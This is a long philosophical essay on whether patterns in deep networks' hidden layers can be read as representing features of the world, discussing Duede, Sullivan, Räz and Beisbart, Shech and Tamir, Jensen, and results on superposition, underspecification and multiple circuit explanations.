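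Duede also denies that distribution gives a reason for a fine-grained reading. One could argue for such a reading by saying that each unit stands for some small feature and that a whole pattern means whatever its small features add up to. Most units then have a meaning, and someone has to find out what each one is. Or one could say that single units mean nothing and that only patterns across a layer stand for features of the target. That fits the mixed responses better, but someone has to show which patterns are meaningful, because a layer of 1,024 units has endlessly many possible patterns.

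The word "distributed" describes how a network would store its contents if it had any. Hinton warned against treating distributed representations as an alternative to more abstract schemes, such as networks of labelled concepts, because they could implement those schemes. The argument from distribution therefore removes an objection to fine-grained readings but does not support them.

The evidence about single units is mixed. Bowers, an experimental psychologist, cites recordings from deep networks in which single units learned to respond selectively to meaningful categories as evidence against the older psychological theory that all knowledge is distributed. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reviews the doubts that have grown since. Researchers attribute the mixed responses of single neurons to *superposition*, in which a network packs many features into fewer units. Sparse combinations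 of a layer's units, by contrast, seem to pick out single recognisable patterns fairly consistently.

This evidence is a problem for the 2025 version of the argument, whose premise is that there is no good general reason to believe in "stable, local subrepresentations". If "local" means confined to a single unit, most researchers would now agree with the premise, and the conclusion isn't very interesting. If a direction in a layer (a fixed weighted combination of its units) also counts as local, the evidence has increasingly counted against the premise since 2023, at least for image and language models, because some directions look a lot like parts with a meaning of their own.

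It's too early to say that directions are the right parts. In the discussion of a LessWrong essay, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one commenter cites research showing that one-dimensional features are not enough. The standard example is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and neither means much by itself. The commenter adds that the hypothesis is at least bold enough for evidence to count against it. Researchers are having more success finding parts than when Duede first wrote, but they are still revising their idea of what the parts are.

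### Do networks learn concepts?

Two philosophers have examined the evidence that hidden layers encode concepts, and both reach a mixed verdict. Tim Räz looks at methods for finding *emergent concepts*, which a network learns in training even though nobody built them in or included them among its labels. For example, an animal classifier whose only labels are "cat", "dog" and "cow" might learn the concept of an ear.

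One method, network dissection, uses images in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to a concept. For each unit, it measures how well the area A where the unit is most active overlaps with the marked area C:

overlap score = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

If each area has 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or one third. The researcher labels the unit with the highest-scoring concept if that score is above a threshold. Another method, feature visualisation, adjusts an image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible. A person then says what the image looks like.

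Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) looks for directions instead. To study the concept "striped", the researcher collects striped images and random images and trains a linear probe to separate their activations in a layer. The vector v points across the probe's boundary towards the striped side. The researcher then takes images of zebras and calculates how much a small step along v would change the network's score for "zebra":

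S(x) = ∇F(h(x)) · v

Here h(x) is the layer's activation for image x, and F is the rest of the network, which turns that activation into the zebra score. The result is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. If this share is much higher for v than for vectors made from random sets of images, the zebra score is sensitive to whatever v picks out.

Räz thinks these methods provide evidence that networks learn non-trivial relations between concepts, such as the one between stripes and zebras. He also thinks the methods do not reliably identify which concepts a network has learned. The user has to specify or recognise each concept through a set of examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. A set of striped images might also share high contrast, regular spacing or a lot of fabric. Räz suggests combining the methods and using synthetic images, in which a researcher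 can vary the stripes while holding the contrast fixed. This would rule out some rival interpretations, but only those the researcher thought of.

Timo Freiesleben, whose property descriptors use only a network's whole function, concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, but that the evidence is against their representing them in individual units. He is responding to the widespread belief that networks must develop abstract human concepts to do hard tasks and that they store these concepts in individual units. The possibility of non-human concepts matters most for discovery. If a network can use such concepts, a familiar label may fit only because it's the closest word available, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the label than it would be if the network had to use our concepts.

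Boge (2024) discusses the same possibility in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Boge thinks deep networks are special as scientific tools because they develop *functional concept proxies*, substructures that give a network some of the abilities that a concept gives a person. Boge worries that a network may succeed because it has picked up real features of the data that human researchers can't recognise. The paper calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, in contrast to the usual worry that a network is like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

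If the network is in this position, its hidden layers contain information about the world, but the scientist still isn't justified in saying what that information is. Duede's argument therefore applies even to a network that has learned a law of nature, as long as nobody can tell which pattern in the layers corresponds to it.

### The argument from predictive success

Many scientists would answer Duede more bluntly that a network couldn't predict so well unless it had captured how the world works. Philosophers call a version of this the *no miracles argument* for scientific realism, which Hilary Putnam put forward in 1975. It holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least approximately true, so they probably are.

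*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* (2024) extends the argument to systems such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It concludes that if the standard argument is sound, then the argument for AI systems is too, and successful AI systems accurately represent critical aspects of their targets. The paper rejects one common version of the standard argument and relies on one based on how often predictions succeed.

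Predictive success by itself can be weak evidence that a network tracks the real structure of its target if few networks do. Suppose that only one network in 1,000 does, that it predicts well, and that each of the others has a 5% chance of predicting well anyway. About 51 networks would then predict well, but only one of them would track its target's structure.

Now suppose we don't know how many networks track the structure, but we observe that 500 of the 1,000 succeed. If T of them track it, and all of those succeed, then:

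T + 0.05 × (1,000 − T) = 500

T is then about 474, so around 95% of the successful networks track the structure. A high rate of success in the field rules out the pessimistic starting point. But this result assumes that a network that doesn't track the structure has a 5% chance of success. If that chance is 40%, T falls to about 167, and only a third of the successful networks track the structure.

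For deep networks, this chance could easily be high. Developers try many designs and keep the ones that do well. The test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, so a network that relies on a regularity found only in that source will pass the test. ElemNet had a low average error but failed in Bartel and colleagues' search for stable compounds. Whether a network's success needs explaining depends on how hard the test was.

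The argument's own defenders have revised it. A talk abstract, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, announces two doubts about the speaker's earlier AI argument and a replacement based on a new concept, "quasi-representation". The follow-up paper, *Explaining AI's successes*, presents a no miracles argument for quasi-representations. The change of conclusion suggests that even sympathetic philosophers don't think success is enough to establish ordinary scientific representation.

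Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, probably gives the most careful defence of the link between success and structure. On this account, an agent has *systematic understanding* of a property of a target if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities, is connected to the target by stable bridge principles, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real if some finite description of it compresses the data and predicts much better than chance. The taxi tariff is a real regularity because two numbers replace a whole table of fares.

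Freeborn treats this kind of understanding as a matter of degree, with pure memorisation at the bottom. He cites experiments in which networks learned random labels without error, though the same architecture generalised well when the labels were real. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned structure, and only good predictions on new data can count. On that basis he argues that deep networks often do achieve systematic understanding.

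One of his illustrations shows how little this implies about the hidden parts. He trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 24 units, to reproduce a smooth landscape with a central peak and a crater to one side. Its units use the same nonlinear function as ElemNet's, with a threshold at zero. The network as a whole therefore divides its inputs into regions, and in region k it computes a simple linear function:

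f(x) = A_k x + b_k

The learned landscape is made of flat pieces joined at folds. It follows the peak and the crater closely, so the network gives good estimates of height. But the real landscape is smooth, and the folds come from the thresholds of the network's units. A geologist who interpreted a fold as a fault line would be mistaking an effect of the activation function for a feature of the terrain.

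Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion about networks as a whole. His *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is that they generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. Their representations are often misaligned with the target's natural variables, and their competence is often spread over fragments that each work in a limited region. So the best recent defence of the argument from success also supports Duede's view of hidden parts. Freeborn's examples also come from geometry, algebra and game dynamics, where the target is well defined and the bridge principles are fairly transparent, whereas finding those principles would be most of the work in an unfamiliar science.

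The first step of Duede's argument is that predictive success on hard tests is a good reason to think that the whole network tracks something about its target. Concluding that a particular pattern in layer 5 does so too requires assuming that the network stores its knowledge in separately meaningful parts. Predictive success doesn't support that assumption, because the network would predict just as well if the assumption were false.

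### What interventions add

The opacity premise has weakened more than the others. Since 2023, researchers have got much better at finding features with sparse autoencoders and then changing them to see the effects. In 2024, Anthropic described a feature in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

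This is very strong evidence of use, because the feature's label correctly predicted what happened when the researchers turned the feature up. The experiment also gives some support to the claim about content, since it would be odd for a feature that stood for something else to have that effect. Anyone who says that hidden states are unreadable has to explain results like this one.

But the model's reply was false. The intervention would have changed the output whatever was true of bridges or of Claude. Likewise, if pushing the activations of a scientific network such as ElemNet in the direction of charge balance lowered the predicted enthalpies, the cause could still be a quirk in how the database was compiled.

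We can tell that the label "Golden Gate Bridge" is sensible because we already know about the bridge. Researchers can check the feature against thousands of texts and pictures that do or don't concern the bridge. They have no such examples for an undiscovered chemical property. It therefore makes sense to weaken the opacity premise to say that inspection and experiment can now reveal a good deal about what a network's parts do and, when people can supply candidate meanings, sometimes what they are about.

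### Never justified, or not justified by default

On a strong reading of the conclusion, nobody is ever justified in drawing a world-directed interpretation from a network's hidden layers. On a weak reading, this is not justified by default, meaning that good predictions and the presence of a pattern in those layers are not enough.

The premises support only the weak reading. They imply that there is no reason *in general* to believe that hidden parts stand for features of the target, but there could still be a reason in a particular case. The taxi network is a counterexample to the strong reading. A pattern in its hidden layer passes Harding's tests for representing the number of minutes, and the company's tariff shows that minutes affect the fare. Someone with this evidence is justified in concluding that the pattern stands for a feature of the trip and of the tariff, without assuming that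 the network is fine-grained.

Even the weak reading needs qualifying, because the default can change for a whole class of networks. If researchers checked a particular kind of feature in hundreds of image networks and found that it nearly always stood for what it seemed to, the next feature of that kind would deserve some trust before anyone had checked it. The reason for trusting it would still be independent, since it would come from the record of past checks. First-layer edge detectors may already deserve this trust, but no comparable record exists for the deeper layers of networks like ElemNet.

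The other qualification is that an interpretation can be unjustified as a finding and still be worth taking seriously. The independence requirement still allows researchers to adopt a reading as a hypothesis and test what it predicts about the target. Predictive success, a clean pattern and a successful intervention can all make the hypothesis more likely. If they give the chemist's new family of elements a one in five chance of being real, that is enough to justify a few weeks of DFT calculations on the compounds it predicts, but not a paper announcing it.

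## What links a model to its target, and what kind of explanation follows

A chemist who finds an unfamiliar family of elements in a network's hidden layers has to connect the pattern to real compounds. Philosophers disagree about how well she needs to understand the network to do this. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the network's opacity matters much less than people think. She attributes the limits on our understanding of a phenomenon to *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between the model and its target.

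### Evidence from outside the network

Scientists routinely ignore the inner workings of their tools. A climate model might have to compute the factorial of 7, which is 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. One program does this by keeping a running product. Another expands 7! into 7 × 6!, then 6! into 6 × 5!, and so on down to 1, before it starts multiplying. Sullivan points out that a climate scientist doesn't need to know which program her model uses.

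A program could hardly help people explain anything if they knew its inputs and outputs but had no idea what it was computing. Sullivan thinks deep networks are less opaque than that. Modellers know how they trained and tested their networks, and they can use saliency maps to catch gross mistakes, such as a classifier that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation shows why the link between a model and its target matters. It began as a *how-possibly explanation*, which identifies a mechanism that could produce segregation, here people's mild preferences about their neighbours. A *how-actually explanation* identifies the mechanism that does produce it. Only many years later did researchers find limited evidence that these preferences are a cause of real segregation. If they had found that institutional racism caused all of it, the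 model wouldn't explain segregation in any real city, however well people understood the model's rules.

Sullivan then compares networks that are about equally opaque but have different links to their targets. One is the melanoma classifier. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, and they use that knowledge to decide whether to intervene. Sullivan therefore thinks the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Its developers trained it mainly on images of white skin, so this holds only for part of the population.

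The poorly supported case is a network that Wang and Kosinski (2018) built to identify sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time, and the figure for women was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that attributes sexual orientation to hormone exposure before birth and predicts that gay people will have gender-atypical faces. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Even a more accurate network could therefore provide no support for the theory.

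This comparison makes a persuasive case that the link matters, but even in the melanoma case the network explains fairly little. A mole's appearance is an effect of the disease, so knowing which moles look cancerous can explain a doctor's decision but not why the cancer developed.

### Whether opacity matters too

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart agree that the link between a model and its target matters, but they think that opacity also limits understanding. They point out that Sullivan's networks are all equally opaque, so comparing them can show that the link matters but not whether opacity does too.

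They also reject the analogy with factorials. A one-line rule gives the factorial of any number, but nobody has such a rule for deciding which digit a handwritten image shows. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has correct labels for 70,000 images. There are 2^784 (about 10^236) possible black-and-white images of the same size, 28 by 28 pixels. Most are noise, but even those that look like digits are far too many for people to label. So "This network approximates the correct classifier" is much less informative than "This program computes factorials."

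Räz and Beisbart are mainly interested in *explanatory understanding*, which requires something close to a correct explanation of why a phenomenon occurs. One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts 78 medical conditions from hospital records. She says it can explain how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from past records. Räz and Beisbart seem right to reply that this explains how a kind of prediction is possible, and doesn't give a possible explanation of schizophrenia. Deep Patient also did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than the development of disease.

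Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can point researchers towards correlations worth studying. They also think networks can improve *objectual understanding*, a grasp of how the things in a domain are connected. This grasp needn't include causes.

Their main argument for why opacity matters is that nobody fully understands why deep networks do well on new data, so a network may succeed for the wrong reasons without anyone noticing. They cite a network that predicted pneumonia patients' risk of death, a case Sullivan also discusses in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*. The network was highly accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Their risk really was low because of how hospitals were already treating them.

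Suppose that without extra care, 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 10% of other pneumonia patients. Hospitals know this, so they give every patient with asthma extra care, which cuts that group's death rate to 5%. A network trained on the hospitals' records will correctly predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for everyone else. If doctors then use these predictions to decide who can go without extra care, they will withdraw it from the patients who need it most.

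Räz and Beisbart describe the model's predictions for some patients as wrong. In the made-up hospital, it would be more accurate to call them right, but for a different question from the one the doctors are asking. This matters because Räz and Beisbart hope that a better theory of generalisation will help. They suggest that a network with a proven limit on its worst-case error would be unlikely to rely on misleading correlations. But such proofs usually cover new cases from the same source as the training data. The asthma predictions would hold up for new patients at the same hospitals, as long as the hospitals kept treating them the same way.

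Räz and Beisbart's argument is stronger when it concerns a particular network. A researcher who learns that this network lowers its risk estimate for patients with asthma knows what to ask the hospitals about. Understanding the model can therefore reduce link uncertainty, and they are right that the two can't be cleanly separated.

Claims about hidden layers depend even more on understanding the model. A scientist needs some description of a pattern in layer 5 before looking for evidence that connects it to chemistry. Sullivan's thesis is plausible when a scientist uses a network's predictions and treats the rest as a black box, but it is incomplete for someone who wants to interpret the layers.

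### Hidden layers as organised information

Shech and Tamir (2023) argue in *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context* that directly analysing a network's learned transformations can improve our understanding of the target phenomenon and reveal how the network organises the relevant information. Their separate information-theoretic account of hidden layers gives a clearer idea of what we could learn from such analysis.

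Let x be the input, y the correct answer and h the activations of a hidden layer. The network computes h from x alone, so h can't contain more information about y than x does:

I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y)

A layer is *sufficient* if the two sides are equal, which means that it has lost nothing relevant to the answer. A sufficient layer is also *minimal* if it keeps as little information about the input as a sufficient layer can, which makes I(x; h) as small as possible. The *information bottleneck*, which Tishby and Zaslavsky applied to deep networks, balances these two aims by looking for a layer that minimises:

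H(y | h) + β I(x; h)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer that h leaves, and β sets the penalty for keeping information about the input.

Suppose a medical record has two yes-or-no entries: whether the patient has a fever, and whether the clerk used a blue form. The two are unrelated, each is "yes" for half the patients, and fever alone determines the outcome y. A layer that copies both entries has 2 bits of information about the record and 1 bit about the outcome, so it is sufficient but not minimal. A layer that keeps only the fever entry has 1 bit about each, so it is sufficient and minimal. A layer that keeps only the form entry has 1 bit about the record and none about the outcome.

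The colour of the form is a nuisance, like the lighting in a photograph of a cat. Shech and Tamir cite a proof by Achille and Soatto that layers become less sensitive to nuisances as I(x; h) falls. Shech and Tamir also look for good organisation in the information a layer keeps. They compare a driver who has memorised separate directions for every pair of places with one who has learned a map. When a road closes, only the driver who learned the map can find another route.

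A scientist could learn something about the world from this kind of analysis. If a network predicts outcomes well for new patients, and its layers have discarded the colour of the form, then predicting that well doesn't require knowing the colour, which is a fact about the patients' records as well as about the network.

But "relevant" here only means relevant to y. In the made-up hospital, patients with asthma are half as likely to die as other patients. A layer that discarded asthma would lose information about who dies, unless other entries in the record supplied it. So a layer could be sufficient, minimal and well organised, and still preserve the association that would mislead a doctor. The information measures don't distinguish between an entry that affects the outcome and one that is only correlated with something that does.

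Shech and Tamir's hypothesis fits this limit. They propose that the target networks help us understand is the relationships among the features that the data represent. They say it is inappropriate to expect a network to also give a causal explanation of why a feature is predictive.

Sullivan accepts this hypothesis for some contexts but calls it model-centric. She says that scientists use relationships in the data as a means of understanding the world. The network can lead them to an explanation without being one itself, provided that outside evidence supports the link. "Model-centric" is a little unfair, because the relationship between asthma and survival is a fact about patients. The two sides also disagree less than it seems, since Sullivan agrees that networks don't provide causal support themselves and says that they suggest possible causes for other research to test.

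### Which details and which failures matter

Shech and Tamir also disagree with Sullivan about what it means for a detail of a model to be irrelevant. By Sullivan's account of their chapter, they use *implementation irrelevance* for details like the colour of a map's ink, which have no bearing on the place the map shows, unlike the way it connects one location to another. They use *functionally approximate irrelevance* when details like those connections still don't matter for understanding in a particular context. In a network, the programming language would be like the ink, and the learned weights would be more like the map's layout. A scientist might still be able to ignore most of the weights if several interpretability methods all identified the same features as the most important.

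Sullivan thinks that what matters depends on what someone wants to understand, so these aren't two different kinds of irrelevance. A passenger using a program that draws a map of the New York subway needs the connections between stations to be right, but doesn't care how the program calculates them. Even the programming language matters to an engineer studying why the program crashes.

This is a good reply, but it weakens Sullivan's case for ignoring opacity. If relevance depends on the question, the weights matter a great deal to someone asking what a hidden pattern stands for. Sullivan herself says that the importance of different features becomes more salient when people work out how to reduce link uncertainty, but she leaves open how much detail they need.

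The other distinction is between two ways the link can fail. In an empirical failure, there isn't enough evidence that the model is connected to its target. In a representational failure, the data or the model doesn't adequately represent the target. Sullivan largely welcomes this distinction and illustrates it with the pneumonia network, which found a real connection between asthma and survival but didn't represent what the researchers needed to know to plan treatment. She suspects that the distinction doesn't change how opacity relates to understanding, though she doesn't argue for this in detail.

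The two failures need different remedies. More records from the same hospitals would make the connection between asthma and survival more certain, but they wouldn't correct the misrepresentation. To correct that, someone has to notice that the records show who died under existing care, while the doctors want to know who would be in danger without it. They could learn this from hospital staff without examining the network's weights, which gives some support to Sullivan's view. But looking inside the network might still be the quickest way to find out that they need to ask.

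### A known dependency with an unknown mechanism

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates the role of networks in explanation and misidentifies what is missing. In Jensen's view, the dependencies that networks discover have empirical support, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms that produce them. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty* and therefore proposes treating networks as *phenomenological models*, which describe how a phenomenon behaves without giving its mechanism.

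A well-known example from physics is the formula that Johann Balmer published in 1885 for the wavelengths of visible light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = 364.5 nanometres × n² / (n² − 4)

Setting n to 3 gives 656 nanometres, hydrogen's red line, and setting it to 4 gives 486, the blue-green line. Balmer found the formula by fitting it to measurements. It described real hydrogen, but nobody could explain why it worked until Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913.

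Schelling's checkerboard has the opposite problem, because its mechanism is completely clear but it is uncertain whether real cities work that way. The pneumonia network is more like Balmer's formula, since it found a dependency that held in the hospitals' records but gave no reason for it. Jensen's comparison seems to fit such cases better than Sullivan's.

Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological ones. They argue that building these models is mostly independent of the theory of the field that uses them. ElemNet fits this description well, since its developers gave it no physical attributes of the elements. If such a model contains a chemical mechanism, its developers didn't build it in.

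Better predictions wouldn't necessarily help identify the mechanism. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that, in the settings where modern machine learning does best, many incompatible mechanisms typically produce essentially the same relationships across the range of the data.

Jensen and Sullivan differ partly in terminology. Sullivan's evidence for the link includes evidence that the causes in the model are the causes in the world, so reducing link uncertainty would often reduce mechanism uncertainty too. Separate terms are still useful because scientists can be sure that a dependency is real without knowing what produces it.

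But mechanism uncertainty can't replace link uncertainty altogether. In the dating-photograph study, the network may have found a dependency between sexual orientation and the shape of people's faces, or only one between sexual orientation and how people groom and photograph themselves. It would be premature to look for a biological mechanism before establishing which it found.

A network's success also doesn't show what an unfamiliar pattern in its hidden layers stands for. Balmer's formula illustrates this problem too. In 1885, n was just a whole number that made the formula work. In Bohr's model, it became the number of the orbit that an electron drops from when the atom emits light, and the 4 in the formula became 2², for the orbit that the electron drops to. So parts of a phenomenological model can turn out to stand for parts of the mechanism. But Balmer couldn't have learned what n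 stood for from the formula's success, because the formula worked equally well before anyone knew.

### What one pattern would justify

Suppose a researcher finds that a direction in one of the pneumonia network's hidden layers tracks whether a patient has asthma, and that removing only this information from the layer raises the predicted risk for patients with asthma. The four positions would support different conclusions about pneumonia.

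| Position | What the finding supports | What a claim about the actual mechanism would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan | A possible mechanism: something about having asthma could lower the risk of death. | Evidence from outside the network, such as treatment records or a clinical study. |
| Räz and Beisbart | An association, which gives researchers a lead. | Outside evidence and a better understanding of how the network reaches its predictions. |
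| Shech and Tamir | An association among the features in the data, and some insight into how the network organises them. | A causal explanation from another source, since the network isn't suited to giving one. |
| Jensen | A dependency with empirical support. | Knowledge of the causal mechanism that produces the dependency. |

On all four views, it would be a mistake to conclude from this that asthma protects people against pneumonia. They disagree mainly about whether the network has supplied a possible mechanism, and it does not seem to have. The direction in the layer would look the same whether patients with asthma survived because they received extra care, came to hospital earlier or had milder infections. These explanations come from people who know about hospitals and lungs. Sullivan could fairly reply that the network prompted the researcher to think of them, but that is a smaller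 contribution than offering an explanation.

The researcher should also check the association directly by comparing the death rates of patients with and without asthma. She can do this only because the records already include asthma. If the direction matched no entry in the records, she could still calculate its value for each patient and test whether that value was associated with survival. That would establish an association between survival and some combination of the entries, but she wouldn't yet know what the combination meant medically.

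## Underdetermination of interpretations

Suppose the researcher does find a medical meaning for an unfamiliar direction in the pneumonia network. A different meaning might fit the network and the records just as well. Part of Duede's complaint about world-directed interpretations is that they are highly *underdetermined*, meaning that the evidence fits several incompatible interpretations equally well. This can happen in three ways:

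- Many networks with different hidden layers can fit the same data.
- Many descriptions can fit the same network.
- Many mechanisms in the target system can produce the same data, and so the same network.

Each kind of underdetermination has its own evidence and remedies. Training the pneumonia network a hundred more times would show how much its hidden layers vary from run to run, but it wouldn't help determine why patients with asthma survived.

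### The price of a coffee

A café charges 3 dollars for a coffee and 2 dollars for a tea, so the bill for a coffees and b teas is y = 3a + 2b. A network with two hidden units could compute this in either of these ways:

y = 3 × a + 2 × b

y = 2.5 × (a + b) + 0.5 × (a − b)

Both networks give 8 dollars for two coffees and a tea. The first has one unit for coffees and one for teas. The second mixes its inputs, as the taxi network did, with one unit that counts all the drinks and another for the difference between the number of coffees and the number of teas.

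Finding the "sum" unit, which counts the drinks, shows nothing about how the café sets its prices. The café may start from a base price of 2.50 dollars for any drink, then add 50 cents for a coffee and subtract 50 cents for a tea. But a café whose owner had never thought of a base price would issue exactly the same bills, and training on those bills could produce either network.

The same trick works for any network with two linear layers. If W_1 is the first matrix of weights and W_2 the second, then for any invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo):

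W_2 W_1 = (W_2 A⁻¹)(A W_1)

The matrix A mixes the hidden units, and A⁻¹ unmixes them before the output. In the café example, W_2 is (3, 2), and A turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Multiplying (3, 2) by A⁻¹ gives the new weights, (2.5, 0.5). Infinitely many matrices are invertible, so infinitely many hidden layers give the same bills.

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which removes a lot of this freedom. If the second café network replaced negative numbers with zero, as ElemNet does, the difference of −2 for one coffee and three teas would become 0, and the network would output a bill of 10 dollars instead of 9. In general, only matrices that reorder the units or multiply them by positive numbers still work for every input.

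However, adding a third unit that computes b − a, with a weight of −0.5 in the output, can make the mixture work again. For the same customer, this unit equals 2, which takes a dollar off the bill and makes it correct. A network with enough spare units can hold many mixtures of its inputs in this way, and ElemNet's first layer has nearly twelve times as many units as inputs.

### Many networks for the same data

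D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. They compare this to having more unknowns than equations. For example, two numbers that add up to 10 could be 4 and 6 or 1 and 9.

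The team retrained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The networks did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular property. A stress test might compare a network's accuracy for different groups of patients, or check whether a small edit to a sentence changes the output when it shouldn't. The variation between the networks showed that training had not settled how they would behave, whereas an equal drop in performance might only have meant that the new inputs were harder.

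This study is quite old and examined what networks do rather than what their layers contain, but it still matters for interpretation. When two networks disagree about an input, at least one is wrong about the target, and their ordinary test scores don't show which.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which relying on the wrong feature improves a network's performance on the training data. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink predicted cancer in those data, so any network that did as well as possible on them would use it. Retraining can reveal underspecification because the resulting networks differ, but it can't reveal a fault they all share.

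Duede draws a stronger conclusion from retraining. Because simply retraining a network changes what every unit contributes, he sees no good reason to think that individual units have contents anyone could specify. This is persuasive about single units, but a pattern can persist while the units that carry it change. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different features, but Hu and colleagues cite a study in which the subspaces those features occupied (the sets of directions they covered together) were reproducible. They also cite work on language models in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the components that carried it out changed.

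So how much do a network's outputs tell us about its hidden layers? Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, answer this for the last hidden layer of networks that choose among labels. For an input x, the activations in that layer form a vector f(x). The network also has a vector g(y) for each label y, and it gives the label this probability:

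p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum runs over all labels y′. A label is likely when its vector fits f(x) better than the others. Many image classifiers and language models have this form. If we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix and adjust the label vectors to compensate, all probabilities stay the same, as in the café example.

An existing theorem shows that if two networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors point in enough different directions, their last layers can differ only by an invertible linear transformation. That would help anyone who wants to interpret the layer, but two separately trained networks hardly ever agree exactly. Nielsen and colleagues prove that near agreement does not guarantee that the layers are related in this way, even approximately.

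Very unlikely labels hardly affect the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of disagreement between two networks' predictions. Suppose two networks both give "truck" a probability of almost 1 for the same picture. One gives "ship" a probability of one in a million and "horse" one in a billion, and the other swaps these two probabilities. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence, but it could mean that one network's last layer places trucks near ships while the other's places them near horses.

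Nielsen and colleagues simulated pairs of networks that differed in this way, with the labels in shuffled positions. They then increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, which made every prediction more confident and reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. But a similarity score that equals 1 when two layers are linear transformations of each other never rose above 0.001.

They also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The last layer placed trucks between cars and ships in one run, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a similarity score of only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' outputs weren't close, with a KL divergence above 1.1, and because the last layer had only two dimensions, which leaves little room for ten classes.

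More encouragingly for interpreters, wider networks tended to end up with more similar last layers in experiments with artificial data. Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance that compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so that unlikely labels count. They prove that networks close enough by this measure must have similar last layers.

These results don't cover earlier layers, where the same question is still open, or networks like ElemNet, which output a single number. Such networks are even less constrained. If two versions of ElemNet made identical predictions, that would fix only one weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and everything else in the layer could differ.

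### Many descriptions of the same network

Choosing one trained network and sticking to it doesn't settle how to describe it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test them all. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including these two:

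(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways, based on the two main strategies in mechanistic interpretability.

One strategy starts by looking for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when the researcher removes everything else. The researcher then assigns a logical step to each unit in the circuit. The assignment is consistent if each unit's activations always match its step. In one tiny network, researchers found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each had about 536 consistent assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the same network.

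The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for places in the network that could carry out its steps. To test a place, the researcher runs the network on one input, swaps in the state that the place has for another input, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm. A mapping of steps to places gets a perfect score if every swap passes this test. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

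As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm strategy. Training a network to compute up to four logical functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. But no network had just one circuit explanation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

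These totals exaggerate the problem for a scientist. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. An algorithm's location matters to someone who wants to edit the network, but it isn't a claim about the world.

Some of the circuits may also be real at the same time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations, from *overdetermination*, where several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. For example, two lamps in a room may each be bright enough to read by, and both are real sources of light. For overdetermination, the paper recommends more targeted interventions, such as switching off both lamps. For underspecification, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to simple ones, but simplicity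 wasn't enough to single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

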